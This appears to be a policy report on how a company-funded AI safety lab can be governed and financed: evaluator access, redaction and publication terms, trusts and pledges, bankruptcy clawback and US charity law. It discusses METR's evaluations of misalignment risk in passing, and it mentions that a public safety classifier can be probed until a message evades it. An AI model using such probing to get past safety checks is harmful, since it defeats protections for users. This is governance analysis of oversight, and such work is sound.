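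A lab also needs access to the whole product. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at the AI company Hugging Face, said at a conference covered in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that an evaluator who tests only a model can miss the effect of the software around it. She also said that reproducing a test may require the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). Similarly, a crisis alert's classifier may perform well in a laboratory even though the people who review its alerts have far too many cases to read.

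Evaluators need less permission when a company publishes its models' weights. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as having "no company involvement", whereas METR evaluated OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in partnership with those companies. If a chatbot company released its classifiers, outsiders would gain some of the same freedom, but they would still need the company's help to study real conversations.

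Broad access brings risks to users and to the lab. Many of Character.AI's users had confided in its chatbots, and a lab with its own copies of such conversations would be an obvious target for thieves. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Researchers can reduce the danger by analysing conversations on the company's computers and taking away only statistics, but this makes them more dependent on the company, which can switch off their accounts.

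Secrecy is another drawback. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to the model by a codename. Anthropic also requires METR to keep the embedded team's work separate from METR's other staff. Such rules would be awkward for a lab that promises to share its lessons with the whole industry. It might need one small team with access to the sponsor's secrets and another that works openly with competitors, and a lab of ten people may struggle to staff both.

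### Who can delay or edit a publication?

A sponsor whose approval is required for every paper can suppress any finding, but a lab that can publish anything could expose a user's identity or explain how to defeat an age check. A workable agreement gives the sponsor no general veto but lists the few kinds of material it can remove. Companies made four different agreements of this kind with evaluators in 2026.

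| Arrangement | Could the company stop publication? | What could it remove or delay? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February–March | No, but it could withdraw from the pilot without public notice | Any non-public information about itself |
| METR's review of an Anthropic risk report, October | Yes | Any part of the review |
| METR's team inside Anthropic, announced in October | No | Material in preset categories |
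| OpenAI's four embedded assessors, announced in November | Assessors publish independently | Confidential information, and OpenAI can request delays |

The pilot shows how a company can affect a report without having to approve it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses that any company could have left silently before approving the use of its non-public information, and readers would never have learned that it had taken part. METR also acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies affected some of its decisions, including which redactions it challenged. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. METR stands by its conclusions. Leaving out a weak claim can be good practice, but an evaluator may hold unflattering claims to a higher standard than flattering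 ones.

The October review's terms let Anthropic veto the whole document, but it used none of its powers. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic removed nothing and that METR changed only wording and some experimental methods, not its conclusions. The review was critical. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards. A company with a veto can therefore let criticism through. But the public sees only the reviews that companies allow, so it cannot tell from them how often companies veto others.

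The newer terms remove Anthropic's veto over METR's embedded team. Anthropic can still require redactions in categories it set in advance, and, as EconoTimes points out, Anthropic also decides whether a passage falls within them. METR can publicly describe how much access it received, and Anthropic's terms also let evaluators at this level say publicly whether they think a redaction was justified. METR (2026) had already assessed the scope of the redactions to an earlier Anthropic report and whether it agreed with the reasons for them.

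A report published on 5 November shows the value and limits of this right. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent over eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore know they are relying heavily on METR's judgement, but they cannot check the redacted evidence.

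The British parliament could not check it either. A committee of MPs asked Anthropic about the redactions, and on 4 December Pip White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, declined in a letter to provide the unredacted report. White wrote that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster, but conceded, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

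Anthropic's reason may be sound, but nobody outside the arrangement can confirm that it applies to every redacted passage. An arbiter chosen in advance by both sides could read the disputed passages and decide whether to redact them. This would slow publication and give one more person access to the secrets. A company might also share less if it could not be sure of keeping a passage out of print. It would have less to lose with research on safety features, because fewer of those findings would help a competitor build a more powerful model.

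Publication delays need limits too. OpenAI can request one, and an assessor who hopes for access next year may find it hard to refuse. A short delay is reasonable when a paper would reveal how teenagers can get around an age check and the company is fixing the weakness. But if the company can keep extending the delay, it can in practice veto publication, especially when the lab is running out of money.

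These rights also last only as long as the arrangement does. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR had too few staff, was too close to Anthropic and had only such authority as the company could revoke. The essay appeared a month before Anthropic published its terms, and the loss of the veto addresses part of the criticism. But Anthropic entered the arrangement voluntarily, and unless the contract sets a minimum period, the company could end the access after an unwelcome report. The lab's agreement should at least allow the lab to announce that the company has done so.

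Finally, a sponsor can misrepresent a paper that it did not edit. Meta wanted to release a statement by its executive Nick Clegg before the first election papers came out, but waited after Stroud and Tucker objected. Tech Policy Press reported that Clegg's post presented the studies as further evidence that there was little sign that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" caused harmful polarisation. Wagner knew of no serious researcher who had claimed that these features alone caused it, and he agreed with *Science* that Clegg's interpretation went too far. The academics had hired their own public relations firm and refused to work with Meta's. A small lab may not be able to afford its own firm, but it can publish a plain summary with the paper and reserve the right to correct its sponsor in public.

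### Who owns inventions, and can staff move to the sponsor?

A lab that builds safety features will produce software and perhaps patents. If its funding agreement gives these to the sponsor, the sponsor can keep a good crisis classifier from its competitors or sell it. If the sponsor later went bankrupt, as Character.AI did, the classifier could be among the assets sold.

The lab should instead own what its staff create and license it to everyone on the same terms, as ROOST does with its tools. This is harder when the work builds on something the sponsor owns. If researchers adapt the company's model or train a classifier on its users' conversations, they may need the company's permission to release the result. The company should grant that permission before the work starts, because afterwards it will know whether the classifier would be useful to a rival. The lab would still have to check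 that the classifier does not reveal anything from the conversations.

Under this rule, the sponsor gives up a possible advantage over its competitors. The rule also creates a safety risk, because someone who wants to evade a public classifier can test messages against it until one gets through. The lab could release its methods and test results openly but require organisations to apply for the classifier. The lab should then decide who qualifies, because a sponsor with that power could turn away its rivals.

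Staff who move between the lab and the sponsor can have personal conflicts of interest. Researchers who hope to work for the sponsor may hesitate to embarrass it, and those who used to work there may have to assess their own past work or that of friends. SE Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges compares this with accounting, where auditors would generally have a conflict if they had lived with or dated the people whose books they were checking. A lab can reassign staff with such ties without proving that a friendship affected their work.

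Shares in the sponsor are easier to regulate. Anthropic's definition of an independent evaluator excludes those who hold equity in the company they evaluate. A lab should apply the same rule to its directors and senior researchers, and the rule should cover any shares they kept from an earlier job.

Strict hiring rules would make it harder to find qualified staff, since many of the people who know how to build a chatbot work for companies that sell one. A lab that refused all former employees of its sponsor would lose useful knowledge of the product. A ban on lab staff leaving to join the sponsor may also be unenforceable, because California, where many AI companies have their headquarters, voids most agreements that stop people from taking another job. A lab there would do better to require staff to disclose any job talks, and then to remove those staff from work that affects the sponsor.

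### Model clauses

A founding agreement could include the following clauses. The numbers are suggested starting points, since no established standard exists for labs of this kind.

1. The company appoints no more than one of the lab's seven directors. An outside panel chooses the first six independent directors, who later choose their successors. Directors serve fixed terms. Only their fellow directors can remove them, and only for misconduct, incapacity or repeated absence. The company cannot change these rules.
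2. The lab's research director decides what to study and in what order. The company may suggest projects, and the lab publishes those suggestions. The lab spends at least one-fifth of its research budget on questions about the basic design of products like the company's.
3. The company gives the lab an up-to-date list of the relevant data, models and product systems it holds, and provides access within 30 days of a request. It may refuse only to protect users' privacy, legally privileged material or trade secrets named in this agreement, and it must explain each refusal in writing.
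4. The lab sends the company each paper 30 days before publication. The company may correct errors and ask the lab to remove personal details, legally privileged material, named trade secrets or instructions for defeating a safety feature. If the lab disagrees, an arbiter whom both sides have already chosen decides within 14 days. The company may delay a paper once, for up to 60 days, to fix a danger that the paper would expose. It has no other power to stop, change or delay publication.
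5. The lab may disclose what kind of material the company removed, whether the lab agreed and whether the removal affects its conclusions. It publishes a list of every study it starts and reports the results of each one. The company does not comment publicly on a study's results until the lab has published them.
6. The lab owns what its staff invent and offers it to everyone on the same terms. The company permanently allows the lab to release work that builds on the company's data or models, provided that the release does not expose users' personal information.
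7. The lab's directors and research staff hold no shares in the company. They tell the lab as soon as they begin to discuss a job there, and the lab takes them off any work that affects the company. Anyone who joins from the company stays off such work for a year.
8. If the company withdraws access or ends this agreement, the lab may announce it, give the reasons it knows and publish what it has already found, subject only to the removals that clause 4 allows.

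## How can the money be committed so that the sponsor cannot withdraw it?

A sponsor gives up the most control when it pays several years' costs in advance to trustees it cannot dismiss. Even then, it can refuse to pay more once that money runs out. A promise of later payments protects a lab less, because courts do not enforce every such promise and a bankrupt company rarely pays its debts in full. A bankrupt company's creditors may also be able to recover money it recently gave the lab.

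### Five ways to fund the same lab

Suppose a lab costs $3 million a year. In the simplest arrangement, the sponsor decides each year whether to make another gift. If the lab publishes a finding in November that the sponsor dislikes, it may have no budget in January.

A *pledge* is a promise of future money, which may not be legally enforceable. A four-year pledge makes it easier for the lab to sign a lease and recruit staff, but the sponsor still holds the unpaid money. If the sponsor stops paying, the lab has to sue the company whose data it depends on, with at most a year's cash in hand.

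If the sponsor pays for the four years in advance, it needs $12 million before interest. At 4 per cent interest, about $11.3 million would be enough if the lab's costs stay steady, or about $11.8 million if they rise by 3 per cent a year. Interest would roughly cancel out the rise in costs, so $12 million is a reasonable sum to ask for. The sponsor can place it in a trust, whose trustees must spend it on the stated purpose.

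An endowment is a fund that the lab invests and keeps, spending only a small share each year. If the lab spends 4 per cent of the fund each year, it needs $75 million to have an annual budget of $3 million. If its costs rise by 3 per cent a year, the investments have to earn about 7 per cent for the lab to continue indefinitely.

If six donors shared the cost equally through a pooled fund, each would pay $500,000 a year.

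| Arrangement | Sponsor's first payment | What the sponsor can still do | How long the lab lasts if payments stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual gift | $3 million | Decline to give again | Up to a year |
| Four-year pledge, paid yearly | $3 million | Stop paying and risk a lawsuit | Up to a year, plus whatever the lab recovers in court |
| Four years in advance, in trust | $12 million | Refuse to add more | Up to four years |
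| Endowment | $75 million | Refuse to add more | Indefinitely, if investments keep up with costs |
| Pooled fund with six equal donors | $500,000 | Leave the pool | Indefinitely at five-sixths of its budget, if only one donor leaves |

Paying in advance delays the sponsor's influence but doesn't remove it. In the last year of a four-year grant, the lab is in much the same position as one that depends on annual gifts. A rolling commitment, in which the sponsor starts with $12 million and adds $3 million at the end of every year, would help. If the sponsor stops paying after an unwelcome report, the lab still has three to four years to publish and find other donors.

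Young AI companies may not have enough cash to commit the money up front. A sponsor losing $8.5 million a month, about what Character.AI was losing before its bankruptcy, loses the equivalent of the lab's yearly budget in about eleven days. Four years of funding paid in advance would equal about six weeks of losses, and an endowment almost nine months. Its managers could afford the annual gift and might manage the advance payment, but they would struggle to justify the endowment to investors.

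An endowment also has a drawback for the public, since it would keep paying a lab that had stopped doing useful work, and nobody outside the lab could easily redirect the money. A commitment of four or five years gives a lab time to complete difficult studies and lets donors reconsider when it ends.

### Meta's trust for the Oversight Board

Meta has used a trust since 2019 to fund its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The board does not build safety features, but its job includes criticising the company that pays for it.

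Meta put $130 million into the Oversight Board at the start. In 2022 the board announced another $150 million, which Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022) described as a three-year commitment, or $50 million a year. Later sums were much smaller. heise's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*, citing Reuters, reports at least $30 million in 2024, meant to last until 2027, and another $13 million in May 2026. The board's co-chair, Paolo Carozza, wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that the latest payment secures its operations through 2028.

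Under the trust agreement published by the Oversight Board (2025), Meta cannot revoke the trust and has given up its interest in whatever it contributes. A trust company or bank holds the money, and up to six individual trustees direct its release for the board's work. These trustees also manage the company that runs the board. Meta may exchange the trust's assets only for others that the individual trustees determine to be of equivalent value. If the trust can no longer fulfil its purpose, Meta and the trustees together choose organisations that protect free expression to receive the remaining money.

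The agreement commits Meta to almost no further funding. The trustees can recommend that Meta contribute more, but Meta may accept or reject the recommendation "in its sole and absolute discretion". Meta must pay more only for certain insurance premiums, if the trust cannot cover them.

Meta also keeps considerable power over the people who control the money. It appoints the individual trustees and can tell any of them to resign, without giving a reason, in the last six months of a term or early in a renewed term, which lasts three years. The December 2025 amendment appears to have lengthened this early period from six months to twelve. If so, Meta can now dismiss a trustee at will during half of each renewed term, up from a third. A trustee who expects to stay on therefore has some reason to avoid a quarrel with the company.

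In April 2026 Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told board members it might stop paying after 2028. According to Platformer's sources, Meta had already cut funding significantly that year and signalled more cuts for 2027 and 2028, and the board's staff expected more layoffs. Meta had also been referring fewer cases and policy questions to the board. The payment in May eased the immediate problem, but Carozza's statement contains no promise about 2029.

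Platformer attributed the possible withdrawal to shifting priorities and pressure on Meta's budget. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026) reported that it came in a year when Meta had been dismantling much of its moderation system. Neither reported that Meta was punishing the board for a particular decision. The board had criticised the company for years, at times sharply, and Meta had kept contributing. The trust appears to have kept the board running after Meta lost interest in this kind of oversight, but its terms did not allow it to make Meta pay for more.

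One option under discussion was for the trust to create a new body to do similar work for other technology companies. The trust's purpose is broad enough to allow this, since it covers "one or more online platforms". But under the agreement, forming a company can require Meta's consent, and moving money to another trust requires it. A safety lab's founders could avoid this problem by letting the trustees take on work for other sponsors without the first sponsor's consent.

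### Philip Morris International's twelve-year pledge

The cigarette maker Philip Morris International pledged money for much longer than Meta did, but held on to most of it. In September 2017 it pledged $80 million a year for 12 years, or $960 million in total, to create the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Philip Morris International's "Foundation for a Smoke-Free World"*.

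The foundation described itself as free from third-party control or influence. But its tax returns up to 2023 showed no funder other than its sponsor, according to *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*, a Tobacco Tactics page by researchers critical of the tobacco industry.

The pledge shrank, then ended six years early. In September 2023 the foundation announced that the agreement was over and that Philip Morris International would make a final grant of $122.5 million. The company had paid $17.5 million that July. Asian Trader reported that the final grant equalled about three and a half years of funding at the rate pledged for 2022 to 2029, which implies about $35 million a year, less than half the original annual pledge.

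Tobacco Tactics estimates more generously, in *Philip Morris International ends funding commitment*, that the grant is enough to last until 2029 at the current annual value. The two estimates probably use different yearly amounts, since $122.5 million is exactly seven payments of $17.5 million. If the pledged rate was still $35 million a year, the company would have owed $210 million for 2024 to 2029 and paid about 58 per cent of that. The foundation received less than the pledge but no longer had to worry that the company would cut its funding again.

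The foundation changed its name to Global Action to End Smoking in May 2024. Its chief executive, Cliff Douglas, told an interviewer that it would accept no more money from the nicotine industry and would look for other funders, in the hope of gaining credibility with tobacco-control advocates. It has invested most of the remaining money in US corporate bonds and government securities, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World Grantees*, and that portfolio is still its main source of funds.

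A final payment of this kind leaves the sponsor with no further payments to withhold. But the organisation chose its earlier staff and projects while the sponsor was still paying, so critics have reason to keep examining that work. The grant was also too small to sustain the foundation at its old size. As an endowment spending 4 per cent a year, $122.5 million would provide $4.9 million annually, about one-sixteenth of the annual amount originally pledged.

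### Money from several companies

The AI Safety Fund is a pooled fund that the Frontier Model Forum set up in October 2023 with more than $10 million. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

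At first an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund, which put some distance between the companies and the choice of grantees. In June 2025 the institute announced that it was closing, and the forum took over. The forum is an association of AI companies, and its founding members are the four companies that gave money. No single donor controls the fund, but it is now less independent of the industry than it was at the start. A funding agreement should therefore name a replacement administrator, or at least state who may choose one.

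The fund has made two rounds of grants. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes the second, which gave more than $5 million to 11 recipients from over 100 proposals. The recipients, including Apollo Research, the California Institute of Technology and SecureBio, work on subjects such as biological threats, cybersecurity and the behaviour of AI agents. None of the listed projects concerns children or companion chatbots. The average grant, a little under half a million dollars, would pay for about two months of the $3 million lab.

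After the second round, the forum planned to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects. Its announcement mentions no new or regular contributions. Pooling protects a lab if one donor loses interest, but less so if all the donors lose interest together or a fall in AI investment leaves them all with less to give.

OpenAI made a smaller commitment that is closer to Character.AI's subject. In November 2026, at the Paris Peace Forum, it pledged $2 million to a network of researchers within the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of AI. The money is for tools for measuring AI's risks and benefits for children, according to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*. Under the accompanying charter, research teams control their own conclusions, and findings will become public even when negative or inconclusive.

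These publication terms are better than those Character.AI announced for its lab, and OpenAI named an amount. But the announcement gives no payment dates or funding period, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI has paid it all or will pay in stages. The sum would run the $3 million lab for eight months, but it could do more as a contribution to a network whose members already have salaries and offices.

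### When a court will enforce a pledge

In the United States, state law determines whether a charity can sue for an unpaid pledge. A New Jersey appeals court found that "the great bulk" of states treat a charitable pledge as an enforceable contract, according to Church Law & Tax's *Charitable Contributions*. In practice, most courts first check whether the charity either gave or promised something in return, which lawyers call consideration, or relied on the pledge, for example by borrowing money, and would suffer if the donor did not pay.

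Whether a charity can claim an unpaid pledge from a bankrupt company can depend on the details. Morton Shoe Company had pledged $10,000 a year to a Boston charity, Combined Jewish Philanthropies, and owed two years of payments when it went bankrupt. A Massachusetts bankruptcy judge allowed the charity's claim for the full $20,000 (*In Re Morton Shoe Co., Inc*; Gabriel, 1984). The charity had agreed to use the money for its stated purposes, which the judge accepted as consideration. It had also relied on its donors' pledges to set budgets, hire staff and borrow from banks.

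Two Arizona charities lost a similar case. In 2005 the supermarket company Bashas' promised a hospital's fundraising foundations $25,000 a year for ten years. It filed for bankruptcy in 2009, and the hospital's side claimed $145,000. The bankruptcy court refused the claim, and federal judge Frederick Martone upheld the refusal in *St. Joseph's Foundation and Barrow Neurological Foundation v. Bashas' Incorporated et al* (2012). The foundations had publicly thanked Bashas', but they had never promised to do so in exchange for the money. They had also finished the building the campaign was for without the missing payments.

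Martone found none of the circumstances that might have made the result unjust. Nonpayment did not threaten the foundations' existence, they had not signed contracts in reliance on the pledge, and no other donor had given because of it. He called it "greedy" to insist on a gift at the expense of creditors who had supplied goods and services. Later that year the two sides agreed to settle for $50,000, and Martone upheld the bankruptcy court's refusal to allow even that.

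A lab with one sponsor could have a better case than the Arizona hospital, since it would probably have to close without the money and might have signed a lease and hired researchers because of the pledge. It can strengthen its case with a written agreement in which the sponsor promises stated sums on stated dates, and the lab promises to spend them on an agreed programme, employ a minimum number of researchers and name the sponsor publicly as a funder. The lab should promise nothing about what it will find. If other donors join because of the sponsor's pledge, their agreements should record that.

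The choice of state may also make a pledge easier to enforce. Under the *Restatement of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, courts would enforce charitable pledges without proof that the charity relied on them. As of 2005, however, only Iowa and New Jersey appeared to have adopted this rule, and Martone doubted that a bankruptcy court should apply it against other creditors even in a state that had.

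A press release is a weak basis for a legal claim to the money. Character.AI announced that it would fund its lab but named no amount or dates. Without a more detailed agreement, a court would have had no sum to award. It is also not known whether anyone relied on the announcement by hiring staff or signing contracts.

### What an unpaid pledge is worth in bankruptcy

Even an enforceable pledge may bring in little if the sponsor goes bankrupt. Lenders with security over particular assets, such as the company's equipment or software, can usually collect from those assets first. The costs of the bankruptcy come next, along with certain priority debts, including some unpaid wages and taxes. A lab with an ordinary pledge is an unsecured creditor, like most suppliers and people with unpaid legal claims, and they all share whatever remains in proportion to the size of their claims.

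Suppose the sponsor pledged $3 million a year for four years, paid the first instalment and then went bankrupt. The lab could claim the other $9 million. If unsecured creditors received 10 cents on the dollar, the lab would get $900,000, less than four months of funding at the pledged rate. It might wait a year or more for the money.

A guarantee from a third party would protect the lab better. A bank could issue a letter of credit, which is the bank's own promise to pay if the sponsor does not. If the sponsor went bankrupt, the lab could collect from the bank without waiting for the court. The bank would charge a fee and probably want collateral, so a sponsor already in financial trouble might not be able to get a letter of credit.

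### When creditors can recover a gift

Payments the lab has already received are safer than promises, but not completely safe. Section 548 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code (Title 11) allows a bankruptcy trustee to cancel certain transfers that a company made in the two years before it filed for bankruptcy. In a Chapter 11 case, the company itself normally has this power and uses it for its creditors' benefit. The section also covers promises, so a trustee may be able to cancel a recent pledge too.

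There are two main grounds for reversing such a transfer. One is that the company made it with actual intent to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors. The other applies even without bad intent, if the company received less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return and was already in financial difficulty, such as being insolvent, having too little capital for its business, or expecting to take on debts it could not pay. Because a gift brings the giver little or nothing in return, the dispute is likely to be about the company's finances at the time.

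Congress added an exception for charitable gifts in 1998, largely so that churches would not have to return donations from bankrupt members. Under the exception, a gift cannot be recovered on the second ground if it was no more than 15 per cent of the donor's gross annual income, or if it was larger but consistent with the donor's past giving. The exception does not apply if the donor intended to cheat creditors.

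The exception does not protect gifts from companies. Section 548 defines a charitable contribution as one "made by a natural person", meaning a human being. The American Bankruptcy Institute describes a case in which Judge Huennekens read the definition this way. The founder of an AI company who gave personal money to a lab could therefore qualify, but the company could not.

Section 544 lets a trustee use the rights that creditors have under state law. Gregory Germain's textbook chapter *Enhancing the Estate* notes that the state period for recovering transfers may be longer than the federal one. In many states it is four years. Section 544's exception for charitable gifts uses the same definition, so it doesn't cover gifts from companies either.

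Character.AI filed on 12 October 2026, so the federal period reaches back to 12 October 2024. Any gift to its lab after the announcement in October 2025 would fall within that period. A trustee would still have to show that the company was in financial difficulty when it made the gift. Its heavy losses would support that argument, but a company can lose money every month and remain solvent if investors have given it enough cash.

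The timing of payments affects how much a lab might have to return if its sponsor goes bankrupt. Suppose a struggling sponsor pays $12 million in advance and goes bankrupt 18 months later. The lab has spent $4.5 million and has $7.5 million left, but the bankruptcy trustee could demand the whole $12 million. With annual gifts, the lab would have received only $6 million by then. An advance payment therefore protects a lab better against a sponsor that changes its mind than against one that is close to failure.

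Under section 548, a lab that accepted a payment in good faith can keep it to the extent that it gave the company value in return, and paying off an existing debt counts as value. If a financially healthy sponsor signs a binding pledge in exchange for real commitments from the lab, its later instalments pay a debt and are easier to defend than a series of gifts. However, a separate rule on preferences allows a trustee to recover many payments on existing debts made in the 90 days before bankruptcy. A lab that earns its money by supplying services to the sponsor also starts to look like a contractor.

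Using a trust does not avoid these rules, because moving money into the trust is itself a transfer. The period can even lengthen to ten years if the sponsor is a beneficiary of the trust and set it up to cheat creditors. The sponsor should therefore have no right to receive money back, including when the lab closes.

People the lab pays are in a stronger position than the lab itself. They can keep the money if they gave value for it in good faith and did not know that the original transfer could be challenged. This should normally protect payments for researchers' salaries and rent. An organisation that received a grant from the lab and gave nothing in return would be more exposed. In the case before Judge Huennekens, a trust acting for creditors was trying to recover money from two churches that had received it indirectly.

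The safest time to fund a lab is while the sponsor is clearly solvent. The lab can ask for audited accounts and a signed statement of solvency with each large payment, and keep both in case a bankruptcy trustee challenges the gift years later. It can also hold some of the money in reserve until the look-back period has passed. For a $12 million advance payment, a $3 million reserve would leave $9 million for three years of work, but cover only a quarter of what a trustee could demand.

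## Which legal form should the lab take, and what must it disclose?

A US lab with one sponsor probably does best as a project inside an established charity, while a lab with many donors can become a separate public charity. If a company sets up the lab as a separate charity and provides all its funding, the lab will usually be a private foundation. A private foundation has to name its donors, but tax law tightly limits what it can do for them. None of these forms requires a lab to publish its sponsor's funding terms.

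### Five forms open to a founder

Three of the forms are types of 501(c)(3) organisation, named after the section of the tax code that exempts charities. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, treats such an organisation as a *private foundation* unless it qualifies for another category. To be a *public charity*, it usually has to get enough of its money from a broad range of donors. A supporting organisation does not need broad support, because it exists to help one or more charities that have such support.

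A supporting organisation gives the company that funds it the least control. According to the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2025), the supported charity typically appoints a majority of the directors, or the same people run both organisations. A looser version requires only that the charity have a significant voice. Tax law also bars large donors from controlling a supporting organisation, so a company could fund a lab that a university or a children's charity controls.

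A trade association, such as the Frontier Model Forum, is tax-exempt under section 501(c)(6) and serves the common interests of an industry. The Forum has a single class of voting members, according to tax data republished on the website Siviq.

The last option is to run the lab as a project of an existing charity, which receives and manages the money and passes it on under agreed terms. Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) describes this arrangement, in which the "sponsor" is the host charity, not the company that funds the lab.

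| Form | Who can control it | What the public can learn about donors |
|---|---|---|
| Public charity | Anyone its bylaws name, including the company | Size of large gifts, but not necessarily names |
| Private foundation | Anyone its bylaws name, including the company | Names and amounts for gifts of $5,000 or more |
| Supporting organisation | Mainly the charity it supports | Size of large gifts, but not necessarily names |
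| Trade association | Its member companies | Size of large gifts, but not necessarily names |
| Hosted project | The host charity's board | Only what appears in the host's combined return |

Character.AI called its lab an independent non-profit. That phrase fits every row except the last, the hosted project, which is not a separate organisation.

### Research that mainly benefits the founder

Every 501(c)(3) organisation must serve a public interest. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Organizations organized and operated for religious, charitable, scientific, testing for public safety* (2019), a lab does not qualify as a scientific charity if it does research only for its creators, unless they are charities themselves. Ordinary testing of a company's products does not count as scientific research. A lab that spent its time adjusting Brightvale's crisis alert to suit Brightvale's app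 would risk failing to qualify on both grounds.

One example in the regulation resembles a lab that builds on its sponsor's model. A non-profit teaches a training programme licensed from its president's company, which also supplies the trainers and sets the fees. If the licence ends, the non-profit must give the company any new course materials for free. The non-profit fails the public-interest test even if the royalties it pays are reasonable. A lab that had to give its sponsor every improvement to a licensed model would have a similar problem, though that clause alone might not disqualify it.

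Tax law also gives a lab a reason to refuse long publication delays. Under the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 76-296* (1976), research that a company commissions from a scientific charity counts as being in the public interest if the charity publishes the results promptly, allowing a reasonable time to apply for patents. If the charity withholds or delays results to suit the company's business, that project becomes an unrelated business, and the charity generally owes tax on the income. The charity does not automatically lose its exemption, so the ruling discourages secrecy but does not prevent it.

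These rules work only if someone checks that labs follow them. In a 2008 manual, the IRS told examiners to look for large, recurring donations from one firm and for research done only for an organisation's creators. Such an examination would come after the lab had been operating for some time.

### The public support test

To qualify as a public charity by the usual route, a lab must get at least one-third of its support from the public, measured over five years. Each donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2 per cent of the lab's total support. Money from governments and from other broadly supported charities counts in full.

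Suppose a lab receives $10 million over five years, all of it in donations. Two per cent of that total is $200,000, so if one company gives the whole $10 million, only $200,000 counts as public support.

| Who gives the $10 million | Public support | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| One company | $200,000 | 2% |
| Five companies, $2 million each | $1 million | 10% |
| Seventeen companies, equal amounts | $3.4 million | 34% |
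| One company gives $6.8 million; governments and broadly supported charities give $3.2 million | $3.4 million | 34% |

Few safety labs will find seventeen large corporate donors. The arrangement in the last row is more realistic, because a single company can still pay for two-thirds of the lab. But most large foundations are private foundations, so the 2 per cent limit applies to their grants too.

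A lab that falls short of one-third can still qualify with 10 per cent if other facts show that it is publicly supported. The IRS considers whether the lab continuously seeks money from the public, whether its board represents broad public interests and whether it provides services directly to the public. A lab with five corporate donors would only just reach the 10 per cent minimum, and a board made up of those donors' executives would weaken its case. The lab in the last section's model clauses would have a better chance, because six of its seven directors are independent.

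Some obvious ways around the limit do not work. The IRS treats a donor and the companies that donor controls as one person, so a chief executive who owns most of the sponsor cannot count as a second donor. Routing the money through a trade association does not help either, because the IRS also applies the limit to gifts from business leagues. If five companies gave through one association, their combined public support would fall from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. A lab may leave "unusual grants" out of the calculation, but these are generally unexpected and come from disinterested donors, and a founding company's gift meets neither condition.

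A new lab does not have to pass the test in its first five years, but it must persuade the IRS at the start that it can expect to pass later. For the sixth year, it can qualify on its figures for either years two to six or years one to five. If it fails on both, it becomes a private foundation from the beginning of the sixth year. A lab with one sponsor could therefore operate as a public charity for five years without finding another donor, then come under much stricter rules.

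A hosted project avoids this problem because the test applies to the host as a whole. If a charity raised $90 million from the public and took $10 million from one company for a lab, its public support would still be 92 per cent. However, the host risks becoming dependent on the company for staff and overheads.

### What a foundation may do for its main donor

A private foundation must not deal with its "disqualified persons", who include its managers and substantial donors. The IRS's *Private foundations* lists the banned transactions, including sales, leases, loans, the supply of goods or services, and any use of the foundation's assets for a donor's benefit. These are banned even at a fair price, because Congress chose to prohibit them outright instead of requiring terms that unrelated parties would agree to.

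A lab that is a private foundation cannot rent desks from its sponsor or buy computing time from it, even at a discount. It can accept both as gifts. According to the IRS's *Self-dealing by private foundations*, a donor may supply goods, services or facilities without charge if the foundation uses them only for charitable purposes.

It is harder for the lab to supply the sponsor with something, and a lab that builds safety features exists largely to do that. Under the IRS's *Exceptions*, a foundation may provide goods or services to a disqualified person if three conditions hold:

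- The work is part of the foundation's charitable purpose.
- The public can get the goods or services on terms at least as good.
- A substantial number of other people actually use them.

The "public" here means those who could reasonably be expected to use the product. For a crisis alert, they would probably be other chatbot companies.

An open-source licence would satisfy the condition on terms, but not necessarily the one on use. Suppose Brightvale's lab releases a crisis alert that anyone may download, but only Brightvale installs it. The lab may then have breached the rules by providing a service to its main donor. It is unclear how many other users would be enough, and a specialised feature for role-play chatbots may have few potential users. A foundation should find other companies willing to adopt a feature before building it.

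Working in the same field as the donor is not enough to justify a transaction. Another IRS guide, also called *Private foundations*, describes an agricultural research foundation that rented offices to disqualified persons whose businesses were in the same general area as its research. The exception did not apply because renting out offices contributed nothing important to the research.

The ban does not cover "incidental or tenuous" benefits, which the IRS says include public recognition, so a company can improve its reputation through its foundation. It may also benefit from people the foundation helps to train. In one ruling, a foundation paid a university to set up an engineering course, and a company that was a disqualified person planned to hire graduates. The IRS allowed this because the company would get no preference in recruiting them. The rules therefore restrict a sponsor's practical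 use of the lab much more than its use for publicity.

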